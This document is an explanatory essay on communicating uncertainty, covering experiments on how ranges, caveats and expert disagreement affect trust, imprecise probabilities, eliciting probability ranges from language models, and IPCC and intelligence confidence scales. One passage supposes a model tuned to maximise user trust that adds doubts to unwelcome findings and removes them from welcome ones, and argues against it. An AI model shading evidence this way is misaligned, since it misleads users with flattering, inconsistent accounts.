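Van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving a best estimate with a range, because that format conveys uncertainty with little loss of trust. But readers who saw that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000 trusted the number almost as much as readers who saw no range, even though the range means that unemployment might hardly have fallen. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* points out that the size of the uncertainty should affect how accurate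 people think a number is. If trust stays the same whatever the width of the range, readers may have noticed the range without understanding what it means. A model can help by saying what the range implies, for example "the true fall could be close to zero".

The fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the EU, and a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and region. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28, while the range made no significant difference. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

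In the last experiment, the BBC showed visitors different versions of a live article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw the rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought it slightly more uncertain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted the number and the statisticians just as much. These readers had volunteered and already thought well of the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might have reacted differently.

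### Disagreement compared with other kinds of uncertainty

*The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) compared four kinds of uncertainty in one experiment with 2,247 Americans. Each participant read a mock news article reporting that scientists had found a danger to farmers. The article was about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food, or vibrating machinery. One version presented the finding without any uncertainty. Each of the others added that scientists disagreed, that important facts were still unknown, that the estimate had a margin of error, or that scientific findings are always open to revision.

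Participants noticed the added statements of uncertainty and could mostly tell the different kinds apart. Only disagreement among scientists had a consistent negative effect. In the climate article, it lowered belief in the claim by 0.20 standard deviations and the credibility of the source by 0.25, compared with the version that stated no uncertainty. In the machinery article, participants found the source less credible when the article described disagreement than when it described any of the other three kinds of uncertainty.

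The food article showed no such pattern. Belief and credibility were lowest for the version with no uncertainty, but the differences were too small to be reliable. Gustafson and Rice suggest that participants already thought scientists disagreed about genetically modified food, so an article that mentioned doubt seemed more believable than one that mentioned none.

All of these effects were very small. The kind of uncertainty accounted for at most 2% of the variation in people's answers, and it did not reliably change what they said they would do. But each person saw only one short article, and Gustafson and Rice think years of news coverage with the same slant could have a larger effect.

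Gustafson and Rice (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, which covers 48 publications reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the negative effects came from messages about disagreement among experts or conflict in the evidence. Seventeen publications found that such messages had a negative effect, and none found a positive one. Messages about gaps in knowledge had mixed results. They report only positive effects or none for margins of error and probabilities.

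That last finding is a little too favourable to numbers. The review's table includes a 1995 publication in which a range around a health risk made people trust the source more but think it less expert. The pooled results of van der Bles and colleagues also show that people trust a number slightly less when it comes with a range.

The review groups several effects of reporting expert disagreement together as "negative". In ten of the 17 publications, readers came away thinking that experts were less certain. If the experts really do disagree, those readers have understood the message. The effect is harmful only where experts agree, as in the experiments that presented a link between vaccines and autism as an open question. Only four of the 17 found that the message or its source lost credibility, although several of the others did not measure this.

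*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Messages about disagreement made people's attitudes to the claim slightly less favourable (d = −0.12) but had no significant effect on credibility. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09) and did not affect attitudes.

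Guo and colleagues also found that uncertainty from the limits of measurement had a small negative effect on attitudes (d = −0.15, based on only three comparisons), whereas Gustafson and Rice had found no harm. But Guo and colleagues' category included vague statements that an estimate "could be somewhat higher or lower" as well as ranges, and Gustafson and Rice had counted that wording as a gap in knowledge. The two analyses therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither gives communicators much reason to avoid a clear numerical range.

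When Guo and colleagues pooled all three kinds of uncertainty, they found that stating uncertainty slightly lowered credibility on health topics (d = −0.08) but not on environmental or technological ones.

### Conflict aversion

Psychologists have found that many people prefer vague sources to sources that contradict each other, even when both leave the same amount of uncertainty. They call this conflict aversion. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues give an example about aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Experts tend to seem less credible when half of them say that studies show a link and half deny it than when they all agree that the matter is uncertain.

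In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (2019), Smithson, Priest and colleagues asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery that had received two collections of 20 works, some of them possibly fake. A pair of experts had examined each collection. One pair might agree that between 8 and 12 works were genuine, while the other might disagree, with one expert saying 8 and the other 12. Participants chose which pair they would hire again.

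In these choices, participants preferred the pair that was jointly unsure 65% of the time when they read a summary of the verdicts, and 57% of the time when they saw the verdict on each painting. Participants therefore showed conflict aversion overall, but a large minority of their choices went the other way.

The dislike of any uncertainty was much stronger. When one pair of experts had agreed on every painting, participants chose it over an unsure pair about 84% of the time and over a disagreeing pair about 82%. Disagreement did no worse than shared doubt in these comparisons, and participants preferred one to the other only when they had to choose between them. Smithson and colleagues say pessimism partly explains the aversion to uncertainty, because participants expected fewer genuine works when the experts were unsure or disagreed. The choices were hypothetical, and no money was at stake.

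Another explanation is that people take contradiction as a sign that the sources are unreliable. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with British and American adults. In the first, 100 people were given two bloggers' estimates of the chance of a good result from a new medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. For half of the participants, both bloggers said 30% to 70%. For the rest, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%.

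The vague bloggers scored 41 out of 100 for credibility, and the contradictory ones scored 24. To measure how attractive each option was, the researchers offered participants an alternative with a known chance of success and adjusted that chance until the two seemed equally good. On average, participants found an option described by vague bloggers as attractive as a known 45% chance of success, and one described by contradictory bloggers only as attractive as a 38% chance.

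Lower credibility accounted statistically for about a third of this drop. That does not show that credibility caused the drop, because people who disliked an option might have rated its sources as less credible afterwards. So in the second experiment, which had 195 people and covered only the medicine, Zhu and colleagues varied credibility by describing the two sources as doctors, as politicians or only by name.

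| Sources | Credibility when both were vague (out of 100) | Credibility when they disagreed (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 62 | 51 |
| Names only | 49 | 38 |
| Politicians | 41 | 26 |

Participants also valued the medicine more when the sources were doctors than when they were politicians, which supports the idea that credibility affects the choice. Disagreement lowered the doctors' ratings by about as many points as it lowered those of unlabelled sources, but doctors who disagreed were still about as credible as unlabelled sources who agreed. 36% of participants rated the contradictory sources at least as highly as the vague ones, and these participants tended to trust others more in general.

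In the third experiment, 240 people first saw two vague sources without an occupation and then two contradictory ones. Half learned only afterwards that the contradictory sources were doctors. For them, the credibility of the contradictory sources rose from 39 to 55, about the same as the 54 for the vague sources, and the medicine regained most of its lost appeal. When people learned this at the same time as the disagreement, credibility remained somewhat lower, at 49 compared with 54.

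Zhu and colleagues conclude that restoring credibility can offset the effect of conflict. However, the comparison was uneven because the contradictory sources gained a medical title and the vague ones did not. In the second experiment, where both groups were doctors, those who disagreed with each other were judged less credible than those who were vague. A model can use this finding honestly by saying who the disagreeing experts are and what qualifies them, but doing so may not remove the effect of conflict.

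### Readers with opposing beliefs

The same statement of uncertainty can raise one reader's trust and lower another's. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on when this happens. In the first, about 600 Americans rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that there was no link. Half of each group also read that this finding was uncertain, and why. The second experiment used the same design to study beliefs about extreme weather, with 1,001 people.

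Stating uncertainty lowered people's trust in the information and its source when the finding fitted what they already believed, and raised it when the finding went against their beliefs. For example, if someone thought the vaccines were safe, a caveat would tend to lower their trust in a report of "no link" and raise their trust in a report of a link. People who thought the vaccines were dangerous showed the reverse pattern, so the effect was not limited to one political side.

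Dries and colleagues expected this result because a caveat moves an unwelcome finding closer to the reader's existing view and a welcome one further from it. They found no sign that stating uncertainty widened the gap between the two sides in either trust or belief.

In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, people's prior attitudes made no difference to how they reacted to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suggest that the message about migration may not have been controversial enough. A net migration figure does not directly contradict anyone's view of whether migration is good, whereas a report that a vaccine can paralyse the face contradicts the view that the vaccine is safe.

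Given these results, maximising users' trust is a poor goal for a model's wording. A model that learned to do this could add doubts to findings users disliked and remove doubts from findings they welcomed. Two people who asked the same question would then get different accounts of the same evidence. A model should express as much doubt as the evidence warrants, whatever the user hopes to hear.

### Whether lower trust is a reason to hide disagreement

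If mentioning disagreement lowers listeners' trust, simple arithmetic shows that the lower trust is often warranted. In those cases, a communicator who left the disagreement out to preserve trust would not be helping the listener.

Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, where both answers are equally likely beforehand. A patient who hears one opinion should be 80% confident in it. Now suppose a second doctor, equally accurate and working independently, gives an opinion too. If the second doctor agrees, the patient's confidence should rise:

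0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

If the second doctor disagrees, the patient's confidence in the first opinion should fall to 50%, because the two doctors are equally likely to be right. A model that mentioned only the first opinion would leave that confidence at 80%, which is too high.

Disagreement can also be a good reason to think less of the experts. Suppose a patient considers it equally likely that doctors in this field are right 90% of the time or only 60%. Two doctors who are each right 90% of the time will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while two who are each right 60% of the time will disagree in 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). After seeing two doctors disagree, the patient should lower the probability that doctors in this field are right 90% of the time from 50% to 27% (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48)).

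The participants who marked down the contradictory bloggers may have reasoned in a similar way. Two bloggers who both say "30% to 70%" can both be right, but if one says 30% and the other says 70%, at least one is wrong and has claimed more precision than the evidence allowed.

Disagreement among experts does not always justify trusting them less. When doctors differ only over values or over what the patient was asking, neither has made a factual error, so their disagreement is weak evidence of incompetence. Lower trust is also unwarranted when a message exaggerates the disagreement, as false balance does by presenting a settled question as an even dispute.

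Zhu and colleagues asked about the credibility of the sources that contradicted each other, not of whoever reported the contradiction, so these findings don't show that people trust the messenger less. There is less evidence about messengers, but it is more encouraging. In one publication that Gustafson and Rice reviewed, readers thought journalists were less biased when their articles included opposing viewpoints. In two of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, stating uncertainty about official figures did not change how much people trusted the journalists who reported them.

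A chatbot that summarises a dispute between experts is in a similar position to those journalists, but if it writes "it is unclear whether this drug works", users may take the doubt as a weakness of the chatbot. Writing "two large trials of this drug reached opposite results" attributes the doubt to the evidence. All the experiments described here used human sources or news articles, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to chatbots.

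People seem to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise, so not telling them that it is weak is likely to leave them too confident. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, gave UK residents an estimate of the share of people with a positive COVID-19 test who would die. Across three experiments with 6,489 people, some participants were also told that the quality of the evidence behind the estimate was high, low or uncertain. Those told it was low or uncertain trusted the estimate less and used it less in their decisions. Those told it was high reacted much like those told nothing about quality.

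Failing to mention uncertainty can also reduce trust later, when the facts come out. In a randomised trial of announcements about a COVID-19 vaccine, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* compared a confident announcement with one that gave a range for the vaccine's effectiveness and explained the uncertainty. The confident announcement had some benefits at first, but its unwarranted confidence did damage once people met conflicting information. The two announcements differed in several ways, so the trial cannot show which difference helped.

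In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a related case with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and the finding later changed. The authority lost less trust if it had stated the uncertainty at the start. Most of the experiments on ranges, warnings and disagreement measured trust within minutes of a single message, so they could not have detected this benefit. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) advises health communicators to consider the long-term effects of stating uncertainty, which may differ from the immediate ones.

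## Stating how thin the evidence is

A model can show that it has little evidence for an estimate by giving a range of probabilities instead of one number, or by giving its best estimate and rating the evidence separately. Decision theorists have mostly studied ranges, while climate scientists and intelligence agencies have developed ratings.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

Ellsberg's 1961 paper also includes a single-urn problem that shows more exactly why one probability is not enough. Of the urn's 90 marbles, 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a player makes two choices between bets that each pay $1.

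| Choice | Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 1/3 |
| First | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Second | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |
| Second | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |

Many people choose red over blue in the first case and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue, while the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way.

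Imprecise probability theory can explain them, because it represents a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Here every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their opinions on the number of blue marbles cover every number from 0 to 60. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue these are 0 and 2/3. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set, and the statistician Peter Walley set out a general theory in a 1991 book.

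A cautious player could judge each bet by its lower expected utility, which *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) defines as the smallest expected value that any probability in the set gives. By this measure, red is worth 33 cents and blue is worth nothing, while "blue or yellow" is worth 67 cents and "red or yellow" is worth 33 cents. The player would therefore choose red in the first pair and "blue or yellow" in the second, as many people do.

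A range also separates "equally likely" from "no idea". For a coin known to be fair, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. For a coin that could have any bias and that nobody has tossed, the range runs from 0% to 100%. One way to measure how little the evidence settles is:

unsettled part = 1 − (lower probability of the event + lower probability of its opposite)

The value is 0 for the fair coin, 1 for the unknown coin, and 1 − (0 + 1/3) = 2/3 for a blue marble.

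Precise probabilities can also combine into a range. Suppose a drug has a 70% chance of working for a patient and a 60% chance of causing no side effects, and nobody knows how the two are related. The chance of getting both is at most 60%, because it can't exceed either figure. It is at least 30%, because the two figures add up to 130% and the excess over 100% must be overlap. A model that multiplied them and reported 42% would be assuming the two outcomes are independent without evidence.

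### The case for a single number

Some decision theorists support Friedman and Zeckhauser's view that a range always implies one number when making a choice. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people need precise probabilities, because otherwise they could turn down free money. In Elga's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5.

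Someone who gives heads a single probability p expects to gain 15 − 25p dollars from bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from bet B. These always add up to $5, so at least one bet must look worthwhile. But for someone whose probability for heads ranges from 0% to 100%, the expected result of each bet could be anything from a $10 loss to a $15 gain. That person may see no reason to accept either bet, and refusing both means giving up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

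Elga claimed that no decision rule for ranges could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found one that does, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that the rule gives odd results elsewhere, and that a good rule may permit someone to refuse both bets as long as it doesn't require them to. They also pointed out that people face similar trouble with goods they cannot compare, and that this doesn't prove all goods are comparable.

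The dispute matters less for a model that advises someone else, because a listener who is given a range can pick one number from it but can't work out the range from one number.

Another problem is that a range of probabilities from 0% to 100% does not narrow, however much evidence arrives. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who started at 50% should move to 80%, but someone who started at 0% or 100% should not move at all, so the range still runs from 0% to 100%. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that a slightly narrower range avoids it. A range of 10% to 90% becomes 31% to 97% after one such piece of evidence and 99.1% to 99.99% after five independent ones.

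New information can also widen a range, an effect theorists call dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on heads. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with the statement showing, so it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Since you know nothing about whether it is true, your range for heads is now 0% to 100%, and it would be the same if the denial had landed face up.

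White thought this showed that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. Defenders reply that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly, since anyone who already thought the statement was true should take the result as evidence that the coin landed heads.

The coin example shows that a narrow range can rest on little evidence, since the 50% was precise only because the coin was symmetrical. A wide range doesn't always mean that evidence is scarce, because two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also produce one. The width therefore needs an explanation, such as "there has been only one small study" or "two large studies disagree".

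### Getting ranges from a language model

*Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) presents prompts that ask a language model for two measurements, one meant to detect ambiguous questions and the other to show how little the model knows. If a question has no answer options, the model first lists every answer that could be correct under a reasonable reading.

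To detect ambiguity, the prompt instructs the model to consider different readings of the question and set a price for a bet on each answer. Each bet pays $1 if its answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The prompt also requires the prices to add up to exactly $1, and a program repeats the request if they don't. This requirement follows an argument by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as fair prices for bets. Someone whose prices added up to $1.20 could end up paying that much for a set of bets that returns only $1. The ambiguity score is the entropy of the prices, which is higher when they are more evenly spread.

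To measure ignorance, a second prompt asks the model for a lower probability for each answer, which is the smallest plausible value, and an upper probability, which is the largest defensible one. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 100%, because the true probabilities add up to exactly 100% and none can be below its lower limit. The program again repeats the request if the response fails this check.

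For a single answer, the measure of imprecision is the width of its range. For the question as a whole, it is the widest range for any group of answers, such as "either the first or the third". With 20 candidate answers there are over a million possible groups, so Yang and colleagues use a limit that is easier to calculate:

imprecision ≤ 1 − sum of the lower probabilities

The limit holds because the model has firmly assigned each answer its lower probability. Only the rest of the total can move between answers, so no group's probability can vary by more than that remainder.

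Suppose two models are asked who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book, the example used earlier. One knows the casts of both films but not which film the user means. The other recognises the two actors' names but does not know either cast. Each is given three candidate answers, and they might respond as follows.

| Answer | Price set by both models | Range from the informed model | Range from the uninformed model |
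|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Holloway | $0.45 | 40–50% | 10–80% |
| Scarlett Johansson | $0.45 | 40–50% | 10–80% |
| Someone else | $0.10 | 5–15% | 0–60% |
| Sum of lower probabilities | | 85% | 20% |
| Limit on imprecision | | 15% | 80% |

The limit is slightly higher than the exact imprecision, which is 10% for the informed model and 70% for the uninformed one. The prices are identical, so only the ranges show which model needs to ask about the film and which needs to look up the casts.

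Yang and colleagues first tested the two measurements on an artificial task that let them control each kind of uncertainty. They gave GPT-5-mini examples of words scrambled by a hidden rule and asked it to scramble a new word the same way. They simulated ambiguity by randomly putting some letters in lower case, so that several versions of an answer counted as correct. With 80 examples, the ambiguity score rose steadily as the share of lower-case letters went from 0% to 50%, while the imprecision from the ranges stayed roughly flat.

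They then fixed the share of lower-case letters at 25% and varied the number of examples. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its ranges narrowed to match. But when it stated its confidence in an answer, that confidence stayed too low and did not reflect the improvement.

On real questions, the betting prompt distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than any of the other methods tested. On one of the two datasets, asking for prices on particular answers clearly worked better than asking the model directly how likely the question was to be ambiguous, which worked poorly. The betting prompt also cost less than half as much as Hou and colleagues' method, which generates clarifications and compares the answers.

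Yang and colleagues checked whether a wider range on clear questions was a sign of a wrong answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure is the average of five runs of 200 questions.

| Questions | GPT-5, single confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
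|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 85.9% | 86.2% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| MAQA (clear questions only) | 75.8% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 73.0% |
| AmbigQA (clear questions only) | 77.6% | 77.1% | 66.9% | 71.3% |

Ranges helped Gemini 2.5 Pro by four or five points but made almost no difference for GPT-5. Newer models have overtaken both, and it is unclear which of the two they would resemble.

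These scores test only whether wrong answers tend to have wider ranges. If every range were 20 points too high, the widths and the scores would be the same, but the numbers would mislead anyone who relied on them. Grading the ranges themselves is harder, since one outcome cannot show whether "30% to 60%" was right. Yang and colleagues also note that a model cannot reveal an ambiguity if it fails to generate a second answer, and that they must assume the model understands the prompt.

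That assumption failed for some older models. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes asking three models for fair betting odds on their answers to questions about cause and effect. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time, but it gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the request was shorter. Yang and colleagues avoid the word "odds" in their prompt and spell out what each bet pays. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead builds sets of probabilities into the model, so there is no need to ask for them.

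### The climate panel's confidence scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a separate rating for the evidence. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Authors also rate how far the experts agree, as low, medium or high.

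Authors use these two ratings to choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but there is no fixed formula. If agreement is low and evidence is limited, authors should report only the two ratings, without a confidence level. In every case, they should explain in the text how they reached their judgment. Doctors have a similar system for rating evidence, called GRADE.

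The IPCC expresses probabilities on a likelihood scale, which is separate from its ratings of confidence. On this scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" means at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. If they have no idea whether rainfall in a region will increase, they must say that the evidence is limited rather than report a probability of about 50%.

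Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors to be as precise as the evidence allows. When scientists barely understand a process, authors should describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they can state the direction and their confidence in it. As the evidence improves, they can give a rough size, then a range, then a probability. A model could follow the same steps. If a user asks how a new tax would affect rents, the model might have good reason to say that rents would rise but no basis for giving a percentage.

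IPCC authors should normally give a probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence level out. Readers who don't know this may not realise that "likely" on its own is supposed to rest on strong evidence.

Confidence labels also explain little by themselves. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises summaries that put "medium confidence" in brackets after a general statement, because the label seems to add no more than "we think that". A reader learns more from the reason for the rating, such as "only two studies have looked at this".

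### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies also rate likelihood and confidence separately. Their rules are in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them. The directive defines seven levels of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, what new information would change it.

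The directive bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst may not write "we have low confidence that an attack is likely", but could write "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." The IPCC has no such ban, and some sentences in its reports call an event "very unlikely" and end with "medium confidence".

American intelligence analysts and the IPCC define the same probability words differently. A 60% chance is "likely" for the analysts but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. A model that uses such words should therefore give the numbers too.

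The 2015 ban came after years of confusion. According to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence levels without explaining them. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, and agencies adopted different criteria. Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence. The paper reports that confusion continued after the ban and that analysts seemed to rate most judgments "moderate" out of habit. It suggests that the agencies could improve the guidance, rebuild the scale, replace it or leave it alone.

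It can make sense to express low confidence in a judgment of high probability, although the National Intelligence University paper calls it "nonsensical" to do so when saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe how the CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure it was part of a weapons programme, but analysts could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. He therefore gave the judgment "low confidence", and Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

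Certainty of this kind comes more from background knowledge than from evidence about the case at hand. A doctor can similarly be nearly sure that a patient does not have a rare disease just because few people have it. After several negative tests, the doctor might give the same probability but could defend it with facts about this patient. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the difference matters most when a decision could harm someone, as in a criminal trial, where jurors should not convict merely because the defendant belongs to a group that commits many crimes.

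### Whether readers keep the two scales apart

People can tell a probability apart from their confidence in it when asked about each directly. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents read short medical cases, estimated a probability for each and rated their confidence in that estimate. For one case, the average estimate was about 15% and the average confidence was nearly 90 out of 100, so respondents were confident that the probability was low.

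Friedman and Zeckhauser also found that people could distinguish aspects of confidence. In one experiment, national security professionals judged proposed actions, and their judgments responded separately to the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information might change the estimate. In another, people without training could consistently tell these three apart when they made political forecasts.

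Readers do less well when they have to interpret a likelihood and a confidence level together. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts contributing to the IPCC's reports. The experts gave the range of probabilities they thought "likely" and "very unlikely" stood for, once with "high confidence" and once with "medium confidence". Under the IPCC's guidance, the confidence level should not change what the likelihood term means.

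| Phrase | Official meaning | Share of experts' ranges within the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

With "medium confidence", the experts' ranges were wider and closer to 50%, so more of them extended beyond the official limits. This reading is natural, because someone who doubts the evidence may well doubt the probability too. But readers can then infer a different probability from the one the author intended, even if they write such reports themselves. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) also found that the relationship between the IPCC's scales was still unclear in three later reports.

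The survey did not test whether separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires, would have helped. Kause and colleagues suggest printing the numbers next to the words, which earlier research found makes interpretations more consistent. Some respondents had a more basic objection, with one asking how anyone could state the likelihood "that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things" when the task there is to explain different perspectives.

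### Choosing between a range and a rating

Suppose again that a patient asks about a new drug, and the only evidence is a trial in which 10 of 20 patients improved. A model could give a range: "Probably between 30% and 70% of patients like you improve on this drug. The only trial was too small to narrow that down." Or it could rate the evidence: "Half the patients in the only trial improved. This is weak evidence, because the trial had just 20 patients and did not compare them with untreated patients."

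The range is more useful if the patient is comparing treatments. If an older drug with similar side effects helps 80% of patients, it is the better choice wherever the new drug's true rate falls in the range. If the older drug helps 60%, the new drug could be better or worse, and the patient may want to wait for a larger trial. A patient told only that there is "weak evidence" for the new drug could not make this comparison.

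The rating is more useful when the main doubt is hard to turn into numbers. The range of 30% to 70% allows for the small number of patients but not for the missing comparison group. If 40% of such patients would have improved without treatment, the drug may have helped only one in ten, even if the 50% improvement rate is exactly right. A model that gave only the range would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

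A rating is also better when any range would be made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has a good basis for saying how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and "between 20% and 70%" would be as arbitrary as "45%". A model in this position should say it has almost no evidence.

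A rating may also affect decisions more than a range does, because readers in the experiments on trust responded to a warning about weak evidence but hardly responded to the width of a range.

Many answers need both an estimate and a statement of how thin the evidence is. A model might tell a patient, "Probably between 30% and 70% of patients improve on this drug. That range allows for the small size of the trial but not for the lack of a comparison group, so the drug's real benefit could be much smaller." Saying what the range covers also keeps the patient from widening it again to allow for the trial's small size.

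## Reporting disagreement among experts and sources

A range or a rating can show that the evidence is thin, but not that experts have split into opposing groups. An average also hides such a split. Suppose a city asks ten engineers how likely an old bridge is to need major repairs within ten years. The average is 50% whether all ten say 50% or five say 10% and five say 90%.

The city should act differently in the two cases. Suppose strengthening the bridge now costs £1 million and prevents repairs that would cost £2 million. If the chance of needing repairs is 50%, both choices have an expected cost of £1 million. But suppose the engineers are divided because five think the main cables have rusted inside and five think they have not, and all ten would agree once someone opened a cable. If the inspection found rust, everyone would say 90%, and the city would spend £1 million on strengthening.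 If it found none, everyone would say 10%, and leaving the bridge alone would have an expected cost of 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000. With an even chance of each result, the expected cost is £600,000 before paying for the inspection, so the inspection is worth up to £400,000. If the ten engineers already agreed about the cables and still said 50%, opening one would be worth nothing.

An average also hides how many people hold each view. An average of 18% can come from ten engineers who all say 18%, or from nine who say 10% and one who says 90%. In the second case, the city would want to know whether the dissenter is the only one who has studied cables.

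### What to say about a disagreement

A good report gives the positions, who holds each one and in what proportion, the evidence both sides accept, the point on which they part, and what would change their minds. A model could tell the city:

"Nine of the ten engineers put the chance of major repairs at about 10%, and one puts it at 90%. They all accept the recent load tests, which found no fault in the deck. They disagree about whether the main cables have rusted inside. The nine rely on an inspection of the outside of the cables. The tenth, the only cable specialist, thinks such inspections often miss rust. Opening one cable would probably settle the question."

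Explaining where the engineers disagree is especially useful because it helps the city see what it needs to find out. It can also reveal that they were answering different questions, for example if one estimated the chance of any repairs and the others estimated the chance of major ones. Describing the engineers' qualifications helps the city weigh their views and may reduce the loss of trust that disagreement can cause.

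European law requires a similar report from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU. Its governing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires EFSA to watch for scientific opinions from other bodies that may conflict with its own. When EFSA finds one, it must contact the other body to make sure they have shared all relevant information, which can settle a disagreement caused by a missing fact. The two must then try to resolve any remaining difference. If they can't, they must publish a joint report on the contested issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. An earlier version of the rule didn't require the report to give the reasons.

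EFSA must also publish any minority opinions among its own experts. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission new studies to check the evidence.

When American intelligence agencies write a joint estimate, an agency that disagrees with the main judgment can record its own view. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons included such dissents. Most agencies believed Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for conventional rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The public version mentioned that some specialists held this view but did not name their agencies, so readers could not tell how much the doubters knew about centrifuges. After the war, American investigators concluded that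 the tubes were most likely for rockets.

### Telling a live dispute from a settled one

Setting out two positions can mislead people if the question is settled. False balance gives a weak view the same standing as a strong one, often because the writer is trying to be fair. *A dangerous balancing act*, an article about science reporting, quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger's alternative: "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

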